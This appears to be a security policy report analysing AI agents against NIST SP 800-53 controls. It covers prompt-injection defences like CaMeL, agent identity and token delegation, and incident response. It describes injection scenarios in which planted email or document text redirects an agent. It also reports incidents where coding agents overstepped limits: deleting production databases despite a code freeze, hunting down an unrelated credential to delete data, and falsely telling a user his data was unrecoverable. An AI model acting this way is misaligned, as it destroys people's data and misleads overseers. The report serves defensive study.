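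This is a strong argument, and the adaptive attacks don't weaken it, because none of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested was an access rule of this kind. Dziemian and colleagues respond to their results by calling for designs that constrain what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about which tools to run.

But the shop is an easy case because each email concerns one customer, and a customer has few rights. An office assistant that answers a manager's question using outside mail and internal files has to combine material that the rule would keep apart, because it could no longer open the files if its privileges dropped to those of an outside sender.

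### CaMeL on one email task

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design for handling prompt injection. It divides the work between two models and puts ordinary software between them.

Suppose a manager at the shop tells the agent, "Send Maria the document she asked for in her last email." Maria works for a supplier. Someone has got into her mailbox and added text to that email telling the agent to send the shop's customer list to another address.

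1. The privileged model reads the manager's sentence and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch Maria's last email, find out which document it asks for, fetch that document, and send it to Maria's address in the address book.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for the name of the document. This model can't call any tools. The planted text may deceive it, but the only thing it can do is return the wrong name.
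4. The interpreter fetches the document with that name, and records where the name and the document came from.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. The recipient came from the address book, so the planted address has no effect. If the quarantined model returned "customer list", the policy finds that Maria may not read that file, and the interpreter stops.

With CaMeL, the planted text could change a value but not the order of the steps or the choice of tools. Li and colleagues describe this as separating control flow from data flow. A parameterised query gives similar protection, since the command is complete before the untrusted value arrives. CaMeL restores the boundary between instructions and data in the program, but each model remains as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

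Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security on AgentDojo, the test NIST's staff had used, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the unprotected system. Many companies would accept that reduction for work involving payments or personal data.

The loss of usefulness may be greater outside a benchmark. If the manager had written "Do whatever Maria asks in her email", the privileged model could not have written the program, because the steps depend on text that it must not see. Li and colleagues note that designs like CaMeL require someone to define the legitimate flows in advance, and that nobody yet knows how to do this fully for agents that take on new and complicated requests.

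CaMeL gives some support to the view that the catalogues already cover defences against prompt injection. AC-4(1) describes software that uses labels attached to information to decide where the information may go, and CaMeL's interpreter does much the same. But an engineer who read AC-4(1) without knowing about prompt injection would be unlikely to think of splitting the agent into two models, as CaMeL does.

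### Perplexity's case for a deterministic layer

In Perplexity's filing to NIST, Li and colleagues apply the same idea to agents already on the market. They sort defences into layers. Input filters reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, training makes the model harder to fool, and sandboxes and flow rules limit the consequences if it is fooled anyway. As a last line of defence, they want at least one layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions "regardless of what the LLM produces".

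The examples are modest: lists of permitted and forbidden tools, limits on how many payments or deletions an agent can make in a given time, and checks on the format of a tool's arguments before the tool runs. The format check applies SI-10 to the model's output. It works there because software can check a value such as a refund amount, which is a number with a permitted range, as reliably as it checks a web form.

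The reasoning behind the layer is that whether filters and training work depends on a model's statistical properties, while people can read and verify conventional code. Li and colleagues also consider tool lists and human confirmation the most mature defences, since many companies already use them. Perplexity sells agents, so it has an interest in persuading NIST that available methods can make agents acceptable. However, it is frank about the gaps, and readers don't have to trust it on its main point, since anyone can test a rate limit.

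Perplexity takes a position between the two sides of the dispute over the catalogues. It says that security principles from 1975, such as least privilege and checking every access, should still guide the design of agents, but that many existing mechanisms fit agents badly. Desktop computers give users broad rights on the assumption that most people mean well, that punishment deters many of the rest, and that everyone acts fairly slowly. An agent can use the same rights at machine speed, and punishments such as dismissal won't deter it.

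### Who writes the rules

AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce its policies on information flow, but leaves the organisation to write them. One person could write the shop's policies in an afternoon. For the office assistant, someone would have to decide which of thousands of documents may go to which of hundreds of outsiders, and keep those decisions up to date. Li and colleagues warn that fine-grained permissions can look safer while requiring policies that are hard to write, verify and maintain. They suggest starting with role-based access control, which assigns permissions by job rather than by person, and adding a limit on the total risk an agent may take. The shop could give its agent the role of a junior clerk and allow it 40 refunds a day, which would limit losses to $2,000 a day.

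When a policy doesn't cover a request, the usual solution is to ask a person. This works for a few requests, but if the assistant asks for confirmation fifty times a day, the manager will start approving requests without reading them, and the log will mostly record approvals that involved no review. Li and colleagues prefer that agents ask only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold set by the user, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

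Good policies also don't prevent an agent from doing harm with actions it is allowed to take. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's own job. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and planted text gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. AC-6 permits this, because an assistant that sorts mail must be able to mark messages. SC-7 doesn't block it either, because no data leaves the system. The summary looks normal, since participants had to hide the attack as part of the task.

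CaMeL would stop half of this attack. The user's request doesn't mention marking messages, so the privileged model would not put that step in the program, and the planted text could not add it. But the quarantined model has to read the emails to decide which are urgent, and if it reads them all together, the text in one can still lead it to leave out another. A careful program would have it judge each email separately, and then the deadline would probably appear in the summary. When the task is to compare several offers or summarise a long correspondence, however, the model has to read everything at once, and a rule about tools and addresses can't detect a slanted summary.

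## Agents that destroyed data without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents doing routine development work deleted live databases at two small companies and, according to press reports, part of a service at Amazon. The people involved published enough detail to compare the incidents with SP 800-53.

Besides AC-6 (least privilege), four controls matter most for these incidents. AC-5 (separation of duties) divides sensitive work so that nobody can complete it alone. CM-5 (access restrictions for change) requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who may change a system. CM-4(1) requires it to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one. CP-9 requires backups. It belongs to the contingency planning family, which dig8ital left out of its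 table.

### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app by describing what he wanted to a coding agent made by Replit. The agent had direct access to the production database, which holds an app's live data. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview version of his app used the same database. SaaStr later published its own account.

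He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the live system, and had repeated his instructions in eleven warnings in capitals. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) also reports that the freeze was in force at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't recover the data, but he eventually recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes.

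Within three days, Replit's chief executive announced separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to the development database by default. Replit also made restoring easier, gave the agent access to its internal documentation and added a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, Replit copies any structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted tables and columns. A user who publishes without checking these changes could therefore still lose a column of live data because the agent deleted that column in development.

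### Kiro and the AWS outage

The facts are less clear in a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system. The agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineer, with the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need approval from a second person, which AWS would normally require.

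Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only the spending tracker Cost Explorer in a single region, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack said the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. Amazon doesn't say in these statements whether the engineer had changed that default.

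The two accounts are mostly compatible. A role with too many permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that a person or a script could have used the same role to do the same thing, but it has published nothing about the task that would help readers judge whether a person would have.

Nobody has reported that Kiro disregarded an instruction or that customers lost data. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second AI-related event had affected AWS. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document on later outages had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

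### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

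1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider.
3. It searched for an access token (a string that a program presents in place of a password) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
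4. It sent Railway a single delete request. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume, which held production data.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, while Crane helped rebuild the records from payment histories and emails.

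Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older programming interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says users could restrict a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious when users created a token, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Restricting the token to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane is partly right, because Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token restricted to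 one type of action, such as managing domains.

### The five controls against the three incidents

| Control | Replit | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Missing: the agent could delete live data | Misapplied: the role was too broad | Misapplied: a token for domains could delete storage |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Missing | Reportedly not required of these engineers | Missing: one request was enough |
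| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Written as an instruction, not enforced | Reportedly weaker than usual | Written as an instruction, not enforced |
| CM-4(1), separate test environment | Missing: one database served both purposes | Not known | Present, but the token also worked in production |
| CP-9, backup | Present, and the data came back | Not known | Weak: PocketOS's own copies were on the deleted volume |

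AC-6, the least-privilege control, would have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS, since neither task required permission to delete production data. It would probably have prevented the AWS outage too, unless the engineer's job required permission to delete that environment.

A second approver under AC-5 could have stopped all three deletions, assuming the approver read the request. The catalogue also has more specific controls that require two people to authorise an action. CM-5(4) covers changes to components that the organisation names, and CP-9(7), which fits the PocketOS case almost exactly, covers the deletion of backups.

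CM-4(1) works only if the test environment is actually separate from the live one. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which a developer told an agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the mechanism is believable. PocketOS had a similar fault. Its staging environment was separate in name only, because a token the agent could reach worked in both staging and production.

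The damage from a deletion depends on the backups. The developer on Reddit kept his version history on the same computer, and the agent destroyed that too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent wiped a finished television season in 2026. The backup system failed, and the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, blamed "the human factor". CP-9(1) requires organisations to test their backups, and a test might have revealed the fault earlier.

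These incidents are strong evidence that the catalogues suffice. The catalogue had a suitable control for every failure, and most of the remedies the companies chose were conventional: separate databases, peer review and delayed deletion. Engineers could have recommended all three in 2005, without understanding language models.

The baselines are less adequate. NIST prescribes CP-9 (backup) and CM-5 (access restrictions for change) at every impact level, but AC-5 (separation of duties) only for moderate and high systems, and CM-4(1) (separate test environments) only for high ones. No baseline includes the two dual authorisation requirements, CM-5(4) and CP-9(7). An organisation that applied the low baseline correctly could still give an agent the same access that Lemkin's agent had. NIST could fix this without writing new controls by adding existing ones to lower baselines for systems with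 agents.

The evidence is also biased toward visible failures. Journalists hear about a deleted database within hours, but an agent that slowly corrupts records using authorized access may go unnoticed. Deletion is also the harm that permissions and backups handle best. These three incidents therefore provide little evidence of how well the catalogue deals with quieter failures.

These incidents do suggest that agents make old lapses more dangerous. Crane's token had excessive rights from the day he created it, but it did no harm while only people worked on the system, because an employee fixing a staging fault would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password and try it. Many organisations have leftover tokens and overly broad roles. AC-6 already forbids them, but companies have got away with applying it loosely because staff rarely use every right they hold. Companies can't rely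 on that with an agent that tries whatever might complete its task.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

Lemkin and Crane had both written rules against what their agents did. The model produces a deletion command as text, the scaffolding passes it on, and the database checks whether the account that sent it has the right to delete. A written rule can affect only the first step, by making the model less likely to produce the command. If the model produces it anyway, the database, which has no record of any freeze, carries it out as long as the account has that right.

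An enforced freeze acts at the last step, like the refund cap in the shop's payment system. An administrator removes the agent's right to write to the database, and every deletion command then returns an error. But in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the account that creates a table owns it and can always delete it. An agent that built the app could therefore still delete its tables after losing its other rights, unless the administrator transferred them to a different account.

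CM-5 also distinguishes defining, documenting and approving a restriction on changes from enforcing it. Lemkin defined and documented a restriction, and approved it as the owner, but he didn't enforce it. SaaStr says Replit's design made enforcement impossible at the time. An assessor could have discovered the gap in a minute by trying to write to the database from the agent's account.

Repeating an instruction helps less than people expect. The same model read all eleven of Lemkin's warnings, so whatever led it to disregard one could lead it to disregard the rest, whereas eleven independent barriers would be very hard to pass. An agent's acknowledgement of an instruction is also weak evidence that it will comply. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands.

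Instructions are also open to interpretation. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive "git commands", which change a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. The agent's reply, which Crane calls a confession, lists the principles it had violated. The model wrote it after the event, in response to a question, so it may not reflect what caused the deletion. The log of requests is better evidence. Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" doesn't depend on the confession.

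SP 800-53 covers advisory rules in PL-4 (rules of behaviour), which requires organisations to tell users what they expect of them and to have users acknowledge it. An agent's standing instructions are the equivalent, and are worth writing because they probably prevent many mistakes. They become dangerous when an organisation counts them towards meeting AC-6 or CM-5.

### Agents compared with employees

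Staff also have written rules and sometimes delete databases anyway, so SP 800-53 includes controls for careless and malicious insiders. PS-3 requires screening people before they get access, PS-4 requires withdrawing access when they leave, and PS-8 requires sanctions for those who break the rules. PM-12 requires an insider threat programme with a team from several departments to handle such cases.

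Controls that limit an insider's opportunities, such as narrow permissions, a second approver, protected logs and quick removal of access, work the same way on an agent that has misread its task as on a malicious employee. Mandatory peer review at AWS is a good example, although The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that even Amazon's staff hadn't always reviewed Kiro's output.

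Controls that rely on an insider's motives work poorly on AI agents. The threat of dismissal deters many employees but, as Perplexity told NIST, it does not deter an agent. Insider threat teams also look for signs of motive, such as a grievance or sudden debts, but the agent at PocketOS was only trying to fix a fault. PS-8, the personnel sanctions control, is still somewhat useful because sanctions can influence the people who give an agent its permissions. It would be fairer to apply it to managers who allow shared tokens than to the engineer who happens to be running the agent.

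Copies of a model share its faults, so they can repeat a mistake that a human clerk might make only once before colleagues heard about it. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. On many computers, a setting called HOME records where a user's personal folder is. The model tried to change this setting to a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened to different users, most often when they had given the agent full access and turned off sandboxing, which confines a program to part of the computer.

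The same uniformity makes correction easier, since retraining a model improves every copy, whereas an employer has to train staff one at a time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, to avoid actions that destroy data. The later deletions show that such training doesn't remove the need for a sandbox.

Shared faults also weaken AC-5 (separation of duties) if a company lets a second copy of the model approve the first one's changes. Two accounts are involved, but a copy that receives the same misleading information may well make the same mistake, so its approval adds much less than a colleague's would. AC-5 refers to the duties of individuals, and an organisation that wants its benefit should require a person to make or approve each change.

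Agents also act faster than people can review, which greatly weakens controls that detect harm but hardly affects those that prevent it. A weekly log review under AU-6 might catch a clerk who is copying files a few at a time, but it could identify a nine-second deletion only after it had happened. A missing permission blocks a request however fast the agent sends it. Railway's 48-hour delay also helps, because it gives people time to notice a mistake no matter how quickly the agent made it.

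Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices their own mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This is one provider's impression, not a measurement, and the agent in the Reddit story did the opposite, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The Replit agent's false statement about recovery is a better reason for caution. A manager can usually trust a clerk who deleted a file to say whether a copy exists, but needs to check an agent's answer against the backup system.

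## Identity and delegated authority for agents

Railway's software deleted PocketOS's data because the request carried a valid token. The token didn't show that an agent had sent the request, or that Crane had never asked for a deletion. Access controls depend on knowing who sent a request and on whose authority. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them, is working out how organisations can establish both for agents.

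In February 2026 the centre published a concept paper with a list of questions for the public, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk by a co-author of the concept paper. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles, which it calls tenets, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The centre now invites comments on a rolling basis, according to the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

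The number of responses shows wide interest, but not that respondents agreed. Booth and colleagues also asked from the start how to apply existing identity standards to agents, so those standards were likely to make up much of the answer.

### What the account controls assume

Four controls in SP 800-53 do most of the work of tying actions to accounts and accounts to people.

| Control | Requirement | Baselines | Assumption |
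|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Specify who may use each account and with what privileges, and authorise access partly by intended use | All | The account's purpose is stable enough to set permissions in advance |
| IA-2, identification and authentication of users | Identify each user uniquely, and link that identity to processes acting for the user | All | A known person stands behind each process |
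| IA-9, identification and authentication of services | Identify chosen services and applications uniquely before they communicate | None | Each service is a known program |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took certain actions | High only | Whoever the credential names is the one who acted |

dig8ital used IA-2 to give agents their own credentials, but IA-9 fits that purpose better, since IA-2 is about staff and others with similar access. No baseline includes IA-9, so an organisation can apply even the high baseline correctly without giving its agents separate identities.

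The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, answered NIST's January request for information about agent security. In the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a working group calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing threat. The group reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in with partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers' agents decide claims under human adjusters' accounts. It gives no figures for how common this is.

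When an agent logs in as an adjuster, the log records the agent's actions as the adjuster's. IA-2 (user identification) appears to succeed because the system has identified a user, and AU-10 (non-repudiation) then produces strong evidence against the wrong party. But the catalogue already forbids this practice. IA-5, which covers passwords and other authenticators, requires people to protect their credentials, and NIST's discussion of the control includes not sharing them. *Back to the Future*, the post by NIST staff that preceded the tenets, likewise describes many of the problems with agents as decades-old problems in identity systems.

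Giving each agent its own account solves that problem, but it is unclear what counts as one agent. Two agents can run on the same model and behave very differently because their standing instructions differ, and the OpenID Foundation finds no standard way to represent this. An agent may also start several sub-agents that exist for a few seconds. AC-2 (account management) requires someone to approve each request for an account, which suits an employee who stays for years. For sub-agents, an organisation would have to approve a type of agent once and let software issue the individual identities. Software can already do this using SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities.

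It is harder to give an agent a stable purpose. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (2026), Artis argues that every credential system in enterprise security assumes "you know what the workload will do before it runs". Booth and colleagues similarly ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable". They also ask what happens when an agent combines data. A user may be entitled to see a list of salaries and a list of sick leave, but the table an agent makes from both is more sensitive than either list.

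Organisations give a finance director broad access without knowing in advance what she will do with it, because they trust her judgement. An agent that uses her login gets the same access but lacks the judgement that justified granting it.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes what can go wrong when a program uses its own permissions to act for a user. The compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing data.

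Each access check was correct because the compiler had permission. It held authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could provide one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

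Some respondents want NIST to pursue this idea. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, asked it to build a demonstration comparing ordinary delegation with capability-based designs. Capabilities would help with agents, but less than they helped with the compiler. The compiler used the wrong source of authority because it had no way to tell which one applied, and a programmer can remove that ambiguity. A language model can have exactly the right capability for a job and still use it for the wrong purpose because of something in its input.

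### One document, traced with two credentials

Suppose a finance director asks an agent to summarise a supplier's tender. Someone has hidden an instruction in the document for the agent to change the supplier's bank details in the accounts system. The director is authorised to change bank details, but she asked only for a summary.

If the agent has the director's password, it opens the tender, reads the hidden sentence and sends the change of bank details to the accounts system. The system finds a valid login with the necessary rights, makes the change and logs that the director made it at 10:02. Investigators would probably begin by questioning her. National cyber security agencies warned in their May guidance on agents that a deceived agent with too many privileges leaves logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*).

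The alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to a service without sharing a password. Its token exchange extension (RFC 8693) can produce a token that names both the person and the software.

1. The director signs in, and the sign-in system issues a token for her. The agent has a separate token of its own.
2. The agent's software sends both to an authorisation server and asks for permission to read from the document store.
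3. The server checks its policy and issues a new token, which lasts five minutes.
4. The agent presents that token to the document store and reads the tender.

In simplified form, the new token contains:

```
sub:   finance-director      (on whose behalf)
act:   summary-agent         (who is acting)
aud:   document-store        (where it is valid)
scope: read                  (what it allows)
exp:   10:05                 (when it expires)
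```

The hidden sentence misleads the model as before, and the agent tries to change the bank details. This time the accounts system rejects the token, which is valid only at the document store. The agent could request a token for the accounts system from the authorisation server, but the server refuses if its policy doesn't allow the summary agent to write there. Ordinary software makes both decisions, and the logs record the refused requests under the agent's name.

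An assessor can test all of this without the model, as with the refund cap. The assessor presents the read token to the accounts system, tries it again at 10:06 and requests a token that the policy forbids. IA-9 (service identification) and AU-10 (non-repudiation) therefore pass the assurance test much more easily than with a shared password.

The result depends heavily on the summary agent having only one job. Suppose the director uses a general assistant that also maintains supplier records. The server's policy must let the assistant change bank details on her behalf, because she sometimes asks it to. When the hidden sentence leads the assistant to request a token for the accounts system, the policy allows the request and the server issues the token. The assistant then changes the bank details. The token correctly names the director and the assistant, which will speed up the investigation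 but doesn't prevent the theft.

To stop it, the server would need a record that the current task is a summary. The `sub` and `act` fields record who is involved but not what the task is. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a token to a particular action on a particular record. The director's own software could therefore register the task with the server before the agent opens the tender, and the server could refuse anything beyond that task. Like CaMeL, this works only when the director's request fully determines the task before the agent reads the untrusted text.

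A narrow token also protects little if the agent can find broader ones. The PocketOS agent searched for another credential after its own failed, and NIST warns that agents with strictly limited access may search for forgotten credentials and use them. Even a suitably narrow token can be dangerous if stolen, because an ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it. An extension called DPoP reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove possession of a secret key. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen organisations store agents' tokens with four-month lifetimes. The foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most work, which also limits the harm if nobody revokes a token during an incident.

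### Agents that call other agents

The director's assistant might pass the tender to a translation agent, which sends it to an outside service that has its own agent. The OpenID Foundation warns that the last service in such a chain may be able to identify only the agent that contacted it, not the person who started the work. It also says existing token formats don't cleanly represent the history of such a request.

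RFC 8693 partly addresses this. Its `act` field can be nested, so a token can list the translation agent and, inside that entry, the assistant that called it. However, the standard treats earlier actors as information only, and the receiving system must base its access decision on the person and the current agent. Enforcing a rule such as "refuse any payment that passed through an outside agent" therefore requires a mechanism beyond the standard.

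Token exchange also doesn't force permissions to shrink at each step. An organisation can configure its server to give the translation agent only read access to one document, or to pass on all of the director's permissions. If permissions don't shrink, one compromised agent may gain access to the systems of several others. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry the original context through a chain of calls and help ensure that authority narrows along the way.

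A service that receives a token from another organisation must also decide whether to trust the server that issued it. The OpenID Foundation says companies often rely on lists that staff maintain by hand. It recommends signed descriptions of each participant that software can check, and gives its own OpenID Federation standard as an example. The foundation has an interest in seeing its standard adopted, but services face this problem whichever standard they use.

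### The ten tenets and what is still missing

The tenets apply to consumers' agents as well as companies'. This is a wider scope than the concept paper's, which did not cover external agents from untrusted sources. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and concedes that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. The tenets fall into roughly five groups. Comparing them with the standards that NIST and the OpenID Foundation describe shows roughly where the gaps are.

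| What the tenets require | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it | SPIFFE and OAuth, within a company | A reliable way to recognise consumers' and other outside agents |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Short-lived tokens, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests | Settled standards for narrowing access along a chain, and a way to know what an open-ended task needs |
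| Human involvement when the stakes are high | Approval prompts | A standard for when and how to ask |
| Permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try | Policy servers, and a common interface to them called AuthZEN | Little, apart from the work of writing policies |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | Protected logs, and tokens that name the agent | A dependable history across several organisations |

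Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the director's case, for example, delegation alone would only have improved the log, and least privilege would have failed if the model could rewrite its own policy.

Identity controls are incomplete mainly because a business doesn't control its customers' agents. If a customer gives an agent her bank password, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The Better Identity Coalition told NIST that existing bot detection mostly tries to block automated visitors, but a bank now needs to recognise those that have a customer's permission. A filing summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls for cryptographic proof linking an agent to the person who authorised it, without exposing their main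 credentials. FIDO, the alliance behind passkeys, is exploring agent credentials that it could bind to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases. Any new method will also have to be at least as easy for customers as sharing a password.

Agents on employees' own computers often run under the employee's account, where central staff can't easily register them or separate their actions from the employee's. An organisation can confine such an agent to a container with its own identity, though this is less convenient.

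Human involvement falls short as a control because people have limited attention. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the victim approves one. Agents' questions can also be a risk, because an agent that can ask the user for clarification can also ask for a password. Some AI providers are working on "flight plans", which let a user approve an agent's planned actions all at once. This should reduce the number of prompts, but it works only if the steps can be set out in advance.

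In the group on access, making access temporary and revocable requires little new technology, and standards bodies will probably settle how to narrow authority along a delegation chain. But no token format can specify the minimal access for an open-ended task in advance if the agent discovers which permissions it needs only as it works.

### Extension or replacement

Most of this evidence supports extending existing standards and practices. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agents are an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm, and that new work should focus on what makes them unique. Artis, by contrast, claims that NIST has formally recognised traditional identity management as inadequate. NIST's own later position is milder than that. The agency calls the established standards and practices the foundation for future agent protocols.

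The controls themselves also need little rewriting. IA-9 requires a unique identity for a service but doesn't prescribe a technology, so an organisation that adopts SPIFFE or token exchange meets the existing requirement better. NIST could make separate identities for agents compulsory by adding IA-9 to a baseline. It could likewise extend AU-10 to payments and other consequential actions by agents in systems below the high baseline.

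AC-2 (account management) is the exception, since it authorises access partly by intended use. For a general assistant, an administrator can only state a purpose such as "helps the finance director", which excludes almost nothing. The organisation could split the assistant into a summary agent, a supplier-records agent and a payments agent, each with a purpose narrow enough to check. The director would then have to choose the right agent for each job, and would lose much of the convenience she wanted from an assistant.

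## Incident response when the agent is the source of the harm

Suppose a finance director's AI assistant is allowed to pay approved invoices. One payment is about to fail for lack of funds, so the assistant moves $40,000 out of the company's tax reserve to cover it. Nobody told it to, no attacker was involved, and its access token permitted the transfer. The company has to decide whether this is a security incident. If it is, the security team preserves the logs, cuts off the assistant's access and looks for the cause. If not, the accounts department may move the money back and leave the assistant running.

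### The legal definition of an incident

US law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines an incident as an occurrence that either jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), the 2025 revision of NIST's incident guide SP 800-61, uses this definition. The definition matters for the catalogue because IR-4 (incident handling) requires organisations to detect, analyse, contain and recover from incidents, and an event that nobody classifies as an incident may never reach that process.

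Anthropic (2026) objected to the definition in its March reply to NIST's request for information on agents, and gave three examples of harm that it doesn't fit:

- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both sets.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
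- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

Each agent used access that someone had granted it, so it arguably had lawful authority. In the salary case, the agent read only documents it was allowed to read, so technically it did not breach confidentiality. Anthropic says that all seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker". It finds the same pattern in other NIST work, such as a 2024 draft on the risks of generative AI that listed misaligned goals, which the final version dropped.

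The objection is partly right. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that permission to use a tool doesn't authorize every use of it, since a company can let a purchasing agent compare offers without letting it place an order. Companies already apply this distinction to employees who use a valid login to look up a neighbour's records. Anthropic also discusses only the branch about lawful authority. If the company had a written policy that only the finance director may draw on the tax reserve, the transfer would violate that policy and count as an incident under the other branch.

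That branch doesn't help when nobody wrote a rule against what the agent did. A company that bars an agent from the personnel system has probably never thought to forbid it from working out salaries. The gap is therefore real, but narrower than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in describing such events as failures in which nothing malfunctioned.

### Control incidents

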